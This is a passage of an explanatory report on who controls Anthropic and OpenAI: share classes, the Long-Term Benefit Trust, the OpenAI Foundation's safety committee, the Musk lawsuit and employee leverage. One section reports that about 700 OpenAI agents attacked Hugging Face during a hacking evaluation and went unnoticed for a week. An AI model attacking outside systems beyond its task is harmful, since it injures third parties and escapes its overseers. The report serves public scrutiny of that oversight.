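The original terms let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) describes this power as "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders. John Morley, a Yale law professor, and his co-authors, both partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advised Anthropic on the trust's design. They wrote that the required majority would rise over time because the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful. The trustees and stockholders could also change the terms by agreement.

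Fried and Reiter call the first of these powers a "kill switch" because stockholders could presumably use it to dismiss the trustees and the directors those trustees had appointed. When they wrote in May 2026, Anthropic had not published how large a majority of stockholders was required.

The listing may have moved this power from investors to the founders, depending on which votes count. If the override required two-thirds of the general vote, including the Class F share, the founders' 61% would fall about 5.4 percentage points short, and they would need roughly one in seven of other people's votes. If the threshold were 75%, they would need just over a third of those votes. Outside investors, with about 39% in total, could not reach either threshold without the founders.

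If only Class A votes counted, shareholders other than the founders would have almost 78% of the vote. They could pass an override that required two-thirds or 75%, but the founders could block one that required 80%.

Thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This would explain why Anthropic created Class E, which gives employees votes but no money. On the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic says only that Class E votes on "certain limited matters". It does not name them there or give a threshold for changing the trust. Libnanews reports that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment but does not state them. Thezvi's reading fits the cover and may well be correct, but the cover alone does not establish it.

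If he is right, the founders in the hospital case could not remove the four Class T directors by an ordinary vote, but they could ask employees to help them change the trust. The people who had pledged the most stock to charity would have the most votes on that change. They might side with the trustees, particularly if their own colleagues had found the danger. The trust would then depend on the staff's support whenever it opposed the founders.

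Stockholders also have a weaker power. Groups that have held enough of the company's equity for long enough can sue to enforce the trust's terms. This could help an investor who thought the trustees were neglecting their duties, but it would not let the investor choose new trustees.

### When the founders leave

The Class F share has a sunset clause that depends on how many founders remain, not on a date. If Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible members for 90 consecutive days, the share begins to wind down. Libnanews reports that Anthropic then takes back the share after another 450 days, without paying for it. The founders' special vote would therefore end about a year and a half after the number of eligible members fell below three. Dissolving the LLC could also end the special vote.

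This clause is stricter than anything at SpaceX or Meta, where a founder can leave and keep ten votes per share. But it might not apply for decades. Three founders are enough to keep the Class F share in place, and any two of them could direct it on most matters. Bebchuk and Kastiel's warning about ageing founders would apply to those two as it did to Sumner Redstone at Viacom, though the two would have to agree to use their votes.

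Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders alone decide general matters and elect the directors the trust does not choose. The trust still elects most of the board if it has kept its Class T share. Class E expires along with Class F, according to thezvi, so any override by founders and employees would presumably end too. The trust could be at its most powerful after most of the founders have left.

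KSL reports that the board will also split at that point into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, so that only one group comes up for election each year. Companies once commonly used such staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually. Delaware law normally lets shareholders remove directors on a staggered board only for cause.

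Anthropic has also prepared for the possibility that the trust loses its power. If the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. If the share lapsed and ordinary shareholders elected all seven directors, a staggered board would slow any takeover. Directors would be elected in groups of three, two and two in different years, so a hostile investor would need to win at two annual meetings to replace a majority. After that, the main protection for the mission would be the directors' loosely enforced duty to balance it against profit.

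### The ice cream comparison

Fried and Reiter, both of Harvard Law School, doubt that people in the trustees' position will serve either investors or the mission well. They use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and who choose their own successors. They found only three companies that had combined such guardians with investors whose interests could conflict sharply with the mission: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

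When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give independent directors authority over the brand's social mission but kept control of finances and operations. The two sides settled their disputes in private for about two decades. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Customers boycotted Unilever, several American states sold its securities, and it lost billions of dollars in market value.

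The directors did not get what they wanted either. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely, including in territories under Israeli control. Fried and Reiter see a similar pattern in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to fire Sam Altman in 2023, after which several safety-minded researchers left to start competing ventures.

Most critics of such arrangements expect guardians to do too little, because they depend on a company that needs investors, staff and revenue. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that risk but add that guardians may also do too much, because they answer to nobody and no one can design a payment scheme that rewards them for benefiting humanity. They can therefore harm both investors and their own cause.

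They considered Anthropic much safer for investors than OpenAI because its trust can weigh profit alongside the mission and appoints only a majority of the board, and because stockholders could remove the trustees. They recognised that this power of removal also weakens the trustees' ability to protect the public, but thought investors would be unlikely to use it if humanity were really in danger, partly for fear of public criticism or government intervention.

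That last argument is less reassuring than it sounds, because the trust's protection would be weakest in the kind of disagreement it was created for. In a real dispute, people would probably disagree about whether the danger existed. In the hospital case, the trustees might believe the testers while investors believed managers who called the risk small. The investors could then dismiss the trustees for being unreasonable, without ever thinking that they had put anyone at risk.

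The comparison is also limited evidence. It rests on three companies, one of which had no public crisis, and Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted two decades before it failed. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that such arrangements might work indefinitely. Fried was himself an expert witness in private arbitration proceedings related to one of these conflicts.

Fried and Reiter's paper studied a charter that Anthropic has since changed. That charter had common stock, preferred stock and Class T, but no Class E or Class F. Fortune (2026) reported on the paper on 1 June, the day Anthropic announced its confidential filing. Fried and Reiter noted that each founder owned slightly less than 2% of the company. They expected a listing to dilute those stakes, which would make it harder for the founders to stop other investors from removing the trustees. Anthropic then created the Class F share, which no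 listing can dilute. If that share counts towards an override, outside investors have lost the protection that Fried and Reiter found most reassuring, and some of their power over the trustees would shift to the founders.

### Are the trustees expert and independent enough?

Thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, but not an AI safety one. Its recent membership supports his view. None of the four people serving in October is known mainly for work on AI safety, although Christiano, one of the original trustees, is a well-known researcher in the field. One of the four has run a health charity, one a think tank and one a central bank. The fourth, Stubbs, has studied the expansion of the universe and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on national security.

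Anthropic answers that the trustees do not need to run its safety programme. When it announced the trust in 2023, the company said in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it did not expect the trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether its leaders have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks even if a rival reaches the market first. Experience of running institutions is useful for that job.

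It is less useful when the directors disagree about technical evidence. Trustees who were unsure whether a model was dangerous would have to decide whether to support directors who wanted to stop it, and those directors might not be specialists either. According to KSL, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee are Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan weighs evidence about drug safety at Novartis, which may be the committee's most relevant experience. Most of the technical knowledge would still come from Anthropic's own staff.

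The trust's independence from Anthropic is also in question. Anthropic chose the first trustees, its leaders advise on the choice of new ones, and it pays the trust's expenses. In 2023 TheWrap pointed out that at least two of the original trustees had connections to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and that Anthropic's leaders were also close to it. The trust's claim to be an outside check is weaker still because it appointed Daniela Amodei, who belongs to the group that controls the shareholder vote.

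However, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so a high share price does not make them richer. They also choose their own successors and need only consult the company. Christiano and Robinson have both left, so their connections are weak evidence about the present trustees. The trust has not openly opposed the founders on a major decision, so there is no known public test of the trustees' independence.

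### The case for insulation from investors

Anthropic argues that investors should have limited influence because the right decision about a dangerous technology may cost them money. It describes its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times. The seven left OpenAI together, helped build Anthropic and have stayed united. Their votes let them accept a delay or abandon a profitable product without worrying that an activist fund will replace the directors they elect.

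Anthropic also designed the trust to avoid a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023. TIME reported that when clients and investors asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. Anthropic's directors must consider shareholders' financial interests, whereas OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. The trustees are also further from management, because they choose directors but do not sit on the board themselves.

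Israel was too confident, because directors appointed by the trust can still dismiss the chief executive, and staff and investors could fight the decision as they did at OpenAI. The separation between trustees and directors only makes a sudden dismissal less likely.

Some evidence suggests that buyers of such shares have done well. Lichtenberg reports Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies that listed since 1980 with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The share structure may not be the cause of this difference, just as it may not be the cause of the early valuation premium that Cremers and his colleagues measured. Three years is also a short period for judging a structure that could last for decades.

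The founders are insulated from shareholders, but they still have a personal interest in a high share price. Each founder's Class A shares were worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, so a delay that lowered the share price would cost them a great deal on paper. If they keep their pledges to give away four-fifths of that money, they have less personal reason to favour profit. But they may still want the shares to be worth as much as possible so that they can give more to good causes.

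## Who controls OpenAI, which is still private?

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI. It appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company that makes ChatGPT, whereas Anthropic's trust elects only four of Anthropic's seven directors. The Foundation can also stop a model's release, which Anthropic's trust cannot do. But everyone on OpenAI Group's board also sits on the Foundation's board, so the Foundation's directors mostly oversee themselves.

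### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's founders set it up in December 2015 as a non-stock corporation, meaning one without shareholders, according to the certificate OpenAI (2017) filed with California's charity registry. OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity.

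In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise more money, and capped what investors could earn from it. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, any profit above 100 times an investor's original investment would have gone to the nonprofit. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary and reserved the right to govern any AGI it built.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement. A public benefit corporation would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed the revised restructuring on 28 October.

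Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers, AI safety advocates and a former OpenAI employee, had campaigned against the change. The table follows the comparison in the group's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the company | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors and can halt releases |
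| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Cap on investors' profits | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's economic stake | About 2%, plus profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

The first row matters most if OpenAI's testers find that a new model can break into hospital networks. Anthropic's directors can weigh the cost of delaying a release against the danger. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's charter allows its directors to consider only the mission, so they cannot count the lost revenue. OpenAI has not said publicly how broadly it interprets "safety and security". For example, the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, although lobbying could affect how safely the whole industry operates.

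### What the Foundation can do

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N, which is unrelated to Anthropic's Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its material assets, or issue more Class N shares. With some exceptions, it also needs approval to create new shares with voting rights on directors.

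Other shareholders can also remove directors, with two-thirds of the shareholder vote. They cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation chooses the replacements. If shareholders thought a board of nine was too cautious, they could remove three directors, but the Foundation could then appoint three who were just as cautious.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee holds the power to halt releases. When OpenAI (2024) formed the committee, Sam Altman was a member and its job was to make recommendations to the full board. Now it can order OpenAI to reduce a risk or hold back a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, but he can attend all of OpenAI Group's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

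In the hospital case, Kolter's committee could block the launch even if Altman and the rest of OpenAI Group's board wanted to go ahead. Those directors also make up a majority of the Foundation's board, so they could presumably try to change the committee's membership or powers. The Foundation would have to tell California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

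The committee has used this power at least twice. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to two models, and that its questions had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed this but pointed out that the public does not know when or why the committee intervened.

In 2025, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony is some evidence against his claim, but it would be stronger if the committee had blocked something that OpenAI's managers badly wanted to release.

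A cyberattack in July 2026 exposed a different weakness, in OpenAI's oversight of its own models. About 700 of its AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. Its staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June, but advised that they did not need to stop it.

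The attack happened during testing, so the committee's power to halt a release would not have prevented it. The committee can also review how OpenAI develops models and demand changes, but it has to know about a problem first. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that they have staff to help them oversee the company.

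### Two boards with mostly the same people

At the restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation had eight directors, seven of whom made up OpenAI Group's board. In July 2026 the Foundation added two people to both boards: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY. It later appointed Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees at Anthropic, to the Foundation's board alone. If nobody has left, the Foundation has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

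This overlap makes the power to remove directors much less useful. If OpenAI Group's board made a reckless decision, the Foundation could replace it only if some of the people responsible voted against themselves or their colleagues. The nine people on both boards must serve the mission when they act for the Foundation, but at OpenAI Group they must balance it against shareholders' interests on everything except safety and security. The attorneys general required them to take annual training on the difference, and OpenAI Group's compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

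*Not For Private Gain* argued that if most of these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's powers chiefly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. OpenAI reportedly considered such powers in February 2025, partly to fend off a takeover by Elon Musk.

Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. OpenAI's website features Nubank and BNY as customers, and Not For Private Gain contends that most of the directors have commercial interests that could affect their judgment. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI. The California terms let OpenAI Group's board decide for itself whether a director's outside ties compromise their independence.

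The Foundation has been slow to build its own leadership. It began looking for an executive director in March 2026 and had not named one by midyear, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the for-profit company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description is hard to reconcile with the Foundation's authority to overrule the company on safety.

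Christiano's appointment is the best evidence that the Foundation has become more independent. He led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests until 2021, and has since worked on testing advanced models for the US government. The Foundation also put him on the safety committee, where he and Kolter can judge technical evidence for themselves. But they are only two of the Foundation's eleven directors.

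### What the attorneys general can enforce

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people Delaware charities exist to serve. In OpenAI's case that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in his state. Both agreed not to object to the restructuring if OpenAI met about 20 conditions, including that the Foundation can appoint directors and the safety committee can halt releases.

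Other conditions require that a majority of OpenAI Group's directors be independent, and that only independent directors sit on its audit, pay and nominating committees. The company must report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission, and its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

OpenAI Group must also publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will follow. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. The promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that it therefore does not legally bind the company.

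The attorneys general reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*. They could also act under charity law if, for example, the safety committee approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons. California's agreement sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco and ends only if both sides agree in writing. It applies only to the attorney general and the Foundation, so a hospital that suffered an attack probably could not sue to enforce it. The public has to rely on two state officials being willing to take on one of the richest companies in the country.

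In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had met, or had probably met, most of the conditions. It raised doubts about the company's safety decisions, the directors' independence and the Foundation's resources. It also noted that OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board.

Christiano now fills that role. He was new to the board, so he might not qualify under a strict reading of California's text, which called for a "current" Foundation director. But Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director with relevant expertise.

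### Who owns OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the company (worth about $130 billion), Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%.

OpenAI then secured $122 billion in commitments in early 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). New shares worth $122 billion would make up 14.3% of an $852 billion company, so every earlier stake would shrink by the same proportion. The Foundation's stake, for example, would fall from 26% to about 22.3%.

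In November OpenAI raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, in a round that could reach $20 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Completes $11 Billion Portion Of Funding At $1.25 Trillion Value*. Raising the full $20 billion would reduce earlier stakes by less than 2% of their size.

| Holder | October 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | About 22% (estimate) |
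| Microsoft | About 27% | About 23% (estimate) |
| SoftBank | Included in the row below | 13% |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | About 42% (estimate) |

SoftBank's figure comes from CNA's *SoftBank completes final phase of $30 billion investment in OpenAI*. The estimates assume that all the promised money arrived, that the Foundation and Microsoft neither bought nor sold shares, and that OpenAI issued no other shares. Any shares issued to staff or for acquisitions would lower the estimates. In September, Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, about 23% of $852 billion, which is consistent with the estimate.

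Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, argued that large technology companies avoid controlling stakes in AI laboratories only because these would raise concerns. At OpenAI, even a majority stake would not let Microsoft appoint a director. Microsoft's influence comes more from contracts, such as OpenAI's 2025 commitment to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Fortune, 2025).

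The Foundation's shrinking stake does not affect its power to appoint directors, but it makes those directors easier for other shareholders to remove. Removal requires two-thirds of the votes. If every ordinary share has one vote on removals, other shareholders needed about 90% of the votes outside the Foundation in October 2025. With the Foundation at 22%, they need about 86%. They would need a smaller percentage if the Foundation had to supply the stock for a proposed 5% federal stake in OpenAI.

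The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation held equity worth $140.2 billion and rights to more shares worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025.

Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant could bias the safety committee towards speed when the public needs caution. Any money from the warrant would go to the Foundation's charitable work, not to its directors, but people who run a charity may still want it to have more to give away. Anthropic's trust has no such financial stake.

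### Altman's position

Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. The company's published ownership split doesn't list him separately, so any shares he has received since would be counted in the employees' and investors' portion. Unlike Musk or Zuckerberg, he doesn't control enough votes to choose the directors.

He needs the support of those directors. OpenAI's old board fired him in 2023 and then took him back, and the company has since made him harder to dismiss. Since October 2025, two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors must agree to remove the chief executive, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The analysis came from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as Musk's expert witness.

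OpenAI Group started with six non-employee directors, four of whom could have dismissed Altman. Vélez and Vince have since joined, making eight. Dismissing him would now take six of them, so any three can keep him in his job.

The Foundation could get around this rule if a simple majority of its directors can replace a member of OpenAI Group's board. Suppose five of the eight directors want to dismiss Altman. If Kolter and Christiano agree with them, the seven have a majority on the Foundation's eleven-member board. They could then replace one of Altman's three supporters on OpenAI Group's board with someone willing to cast the sixth vote against him.

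### Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying its charitable purpose and enriching themselves. Microsoft was also a defendant. He asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and an end to the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. By then he owned a direct competitor, xAI.

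On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury concluded that any harm had occurred before the cut-off dates, which International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* places between August 2021 and August 2022. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it.

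Jurors found that Musk had brought his claims too late, so they skipped the remaining questions, as the verdict form required. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case, points out that they therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's defeat left OpenAI's structure intact, but it did not settle whether the company had been right to adopt that structure.

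Musk said he would appeal, but a party normally has to wait until the court has decided the whole case, so he asked the judge for an early final judgment on the claims he had lost. As of August 2026, according to Mondaq, she had not granted it and he had not filed a notice of appeal. International Business Times reported that xAI had gone to the appeals court, but that was in a separate lawsuit over data-centre trade secrets.

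In the rest of Musk's case, he and xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by restricting investors and making exclusive deals for technology and computing power. Gonzalez Rogers doubted these claims because AI companies compete so fiercely, but she asked for more argument instead of dismissing them. She also appointed a mediator in July to look for a settlement.

### What share structure would OpenAI list with?

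OpenAI has not said which shares the public would be able to buy or what voting rights they would carry. Its October 2025 charter authorises about 17.9 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares in several classes, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The company could amend that charter before listing. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

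The California agreement does not mention a listing, so going public would not end it. But the Foundation can appoint directors and use its vetoes only while it holds Class N shares, which its own board can decide to give up. Investors might press for that before buying into a listing. The Foundation would have to give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or weaker Class N rights. Bonta could not veto the change, but he could ask a court to stop it if he thought the directors had breached their duties. The safety committee's powers do not depend on the Class N shares in the same way.

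If the Foundation kept its shares, a listed OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company, because one holder would choose all the directors. The exchange would then not require most directors to be independent, but the attorneys general's conditions still would.

Public shareholders could also gain the power to remove directors, which they lack at SpaceX and Anthropic, where the founders hold most of the general vote. The Foundation owns only about 22% of OpenAI, so if the charter's rule on removals survived the listing and public shares carried votes, an activist fund could try to assemble the two-thirds majority needed to remove up to a third of the board each year. The Foundation would still choose the replacements.

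## How much power do employees have, and does a listing weaken it?

Employees can influence an AI company by voting their shares, threatening to leave or speaking out in public. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff had no say over who sat on its board, but they helped bring back Sam Altman by threatening to resign together. A listing lets employees sell their shares on the open market, which may make them more willing to resign or more worried about the share price.

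### Votes, resignations and public criticism

Anthropic's staff own a lot of stock, but it gives them little control. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that directors, officers, and current and former staff other than the co-founders could sell up to 316 million shares on the first day of trading. If that was a tenth of their holdings, they have roughly 3.2 billion shares, worth more than $260 billion at the offer price. The founders' 1.7 billion Class A shares carry about 11% of the general vote, so the staff's shares carry about a fifth at most, and less if they include unexercised options. The founders' 61% of the vote would outweigh the staff's share even if all the staff voted together.

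Employees also receive Class E shares. Before the listing, The Information reported that these shares would provide tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). The shares may also let staff help the founders overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they are unlikely to help an employee stop a product release.

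Resignations can do more damage because few people can do the work. In early 2025 a venture capitalist argued in Brookings' *Researchers United* that AI researchers have more power than other technology workers because laboratories cannot easily replace them. One experienced technologist had estimated that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, although the number had since grown. Standout researchers were earning $5 million or more a year. Much of the evidence comes from private conversations, but the high pay suggests that companies badly wanted these people.

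The essay also acknowledges that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone. Executives control the budgets, and other people will take the jobs of those who resign. In the hospital case, one tester who quit in protest might delay the launch by a few days. If the whole testing team quit, the company would have to either find others who could judge the danger or release the model without knowing how dangerous it was.

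An employee can also speak out publicly without colleagues joining in. A tester could tell journalists, regulators and the hospitals about a danger that none of them could have discovered. But the tester might lose their job and, depending on what they had signed, much of their wealth.

### How shares tie staff to a company

AI companies pay much of their employees' compensation in shares, which employees usually earn over several years in a process called vesting. Shares commonly vest over four years, with none vesting until the end of the first year. On that schedule, someone who leaves after two years keeps half the grant and loses the rest.

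Suppose a company grants an employee 40,000 shares when each is worth $10, and half are still unvested after two years. If the price hasn't changed, an employee who leaves then gives up $200,000. If it has risen to $83, the employee gives up $1.66 million. The higher price makes resigning much more expensive, although a rival can offer its own shares to make up the loss.

Employees receive these shares in two main forms. One is the option, a right to buy a share at a fixed price, which becomes valuable if the share price rises above that. Many companies give departing staff only about 90 days to use their vested options. Someone with options on 50,000 shares at $2 each would need $100,000 to buy them. If the shares were worth $50 each, they might also owe tax on a gain of $2.4 million, even though they could not yet sell any shares to pay it.

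A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share, at no charge, once certain conditions are met. At private companies, one condition is often that the company goes public or is sold. An employee can then work for four years and still own no shares, so a delayed listing can keep people in their jobs.

Tender offers let staff sell some shares for cash before a listing, but the company decides when to hold one and who can take part. In 2025 Anthropic bought back shares at a valuation of $61.5 billion. Current and former employees with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The buyback totaled several hundred million dollars, when Anthropic had just over 800 employees.

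OpenAI's employee share sales have been larger. Until the company lists, its employees depend on these sales to cash out their shares. Current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in a deal completed in October 2025, at a valuation of about $500 billion, according to tportal's *AI div spreman za izlazak na burzu*. In June 2026 OpenAI was planning another tender offer at a valuation of $852 billion, partly to relieve pressure from staff who wanted to sell, Mint reported.

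### The revolt at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. The board gave staff few details, and weekend talks about Altman's return failed. The directors then hired a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there.

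On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees eventually signed. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed; he had voted as a director to fire Altman and now said he regretted it. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone, and Microsoft publicly offered to match their pay.

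Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat to resign much more believable. Normally, hundreds of people who resigned together would have to find work separately and might never rebuild their team. At Microsoft they could have stayed together, and Microsoft already had rights to use much of OpenAI's technology. If they had left, the board would still have controlled OpenAI, but the company would have had almost no employees.

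By the following Wednesday, OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back. Only one of the directors who had voted to fire him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the new board.

### Conviction or money?

Many who signed stood to make a lot of money if Altman returned. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. TIME later wrote that Altman's dismissal seemed likely to destroy the company's valuation, and the sale would have been hard to complete if most of the staff had left. The sale went ahead after he returned.

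But employees had other reasons to sign. They complained that the directors had never given them written evidence for their allegations, and many thought Altman was the right person to run the company. There was probably social pressure too. Once most of a team had signed, refusing could look like disloyalty to colleagues and to a chief executive who might soon be back.

These motives are hard to separate because someone who wanted only to protect their shares would have signed the letter, and so would someone who cared only about OpenAI's mission and thought the board had endangered it. Microsoft's offer to match employees' pay adds to the difficulty because it reduced what either person would lose by leaving.

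The revolt is also poor evidence that employees will make a company more cautious. They defeated a board whose legal duty was to the mission, without hearing its full case. Staff could do the same to directors who tried to stop the hospital-breaking model, especially if those directors could not explain the danger without revealing how to exploit it. Employees who knew about the danger might support the directors, but most would not know about it and would have to decide whom to trust.

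### What OpenAI asked people to sign when they left

OpenAI's exit agreements were a clearer test of employees' conviction because speaking freely could cost them money. In May 2024 it became public that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. Employees who leave normally lose only shares that have not yet vested, but these agreements put years of past pay at risk.

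Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring after losing confidence that OpenAI would handle advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign. He expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After a public outcry, OpenAI told former staff it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

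Even if OpenAI never used the clause, the clause could have kept people quiet. There is no good way to count the former employees who had concerns but did not voice them. OpenAI also controlled who could take part in its tender offers, and former staff worried that it might exclude critics. Those critics would have kept their equity but had no practical way to turn it into cash.

Some people spoke out anyway. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's safety work, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic later that month. Altman acknowledged the criticism and said that OpenAI had more to do. Leike's departure embarrassed OpenAI and helped a competitor, but it removed a senior critic from the company. The researchers who care most about a danger may be the first to leave, and those who remain could be less likely to object to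 the next one.

Brookings describes how other employees asked the SEC to investigate their company and wrote open letters calling for better whistleblower protection. Listing would weaken the threat of exclusion from tender offers, because a former employee with ordinary listed shares could sell them on the exchange once the lock-up ended. But a company could still offer departing staff severance pay or early vesting of some of their shares in return for their silence.

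### Open letters across companies

Staff at several companies can speak together through an open letter. In early 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed one supporting Anthropic, which had refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government still declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI took a military contract. The signatories had a clear moral issue and unusually broad support but did not threaten to stop work.

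*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the speed of AI development, had more than 1,100 signatories when it appeared in July 2026, more people than OpenAI employed during the 2023 revolt. But the revolt's organisers could name a single decision, set a condition for staying and offer everyone another job. No single company can grant the letter's whole request, because changing the pace of an industry requires several competitors to act.

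In September Dario Amodei used almost the same phrase in the title of an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic has since committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, though thezvi thinks it still will not slow down alone. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, which gave executives another strong reason to talk about pacing, so it is unclear how much the letter changed their position.

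### When Anthropic's staff can sell

Anthropic's lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most holders and 365 for the co-founders and largest holders. It ends in stages, many of which depend on when the company publishes its results. The table combines the stages reported in Financial Express, with dates calculated from the prospectus of 18 November 2026.

| When more shares become available | Maximum number of shares |
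|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 316 million |
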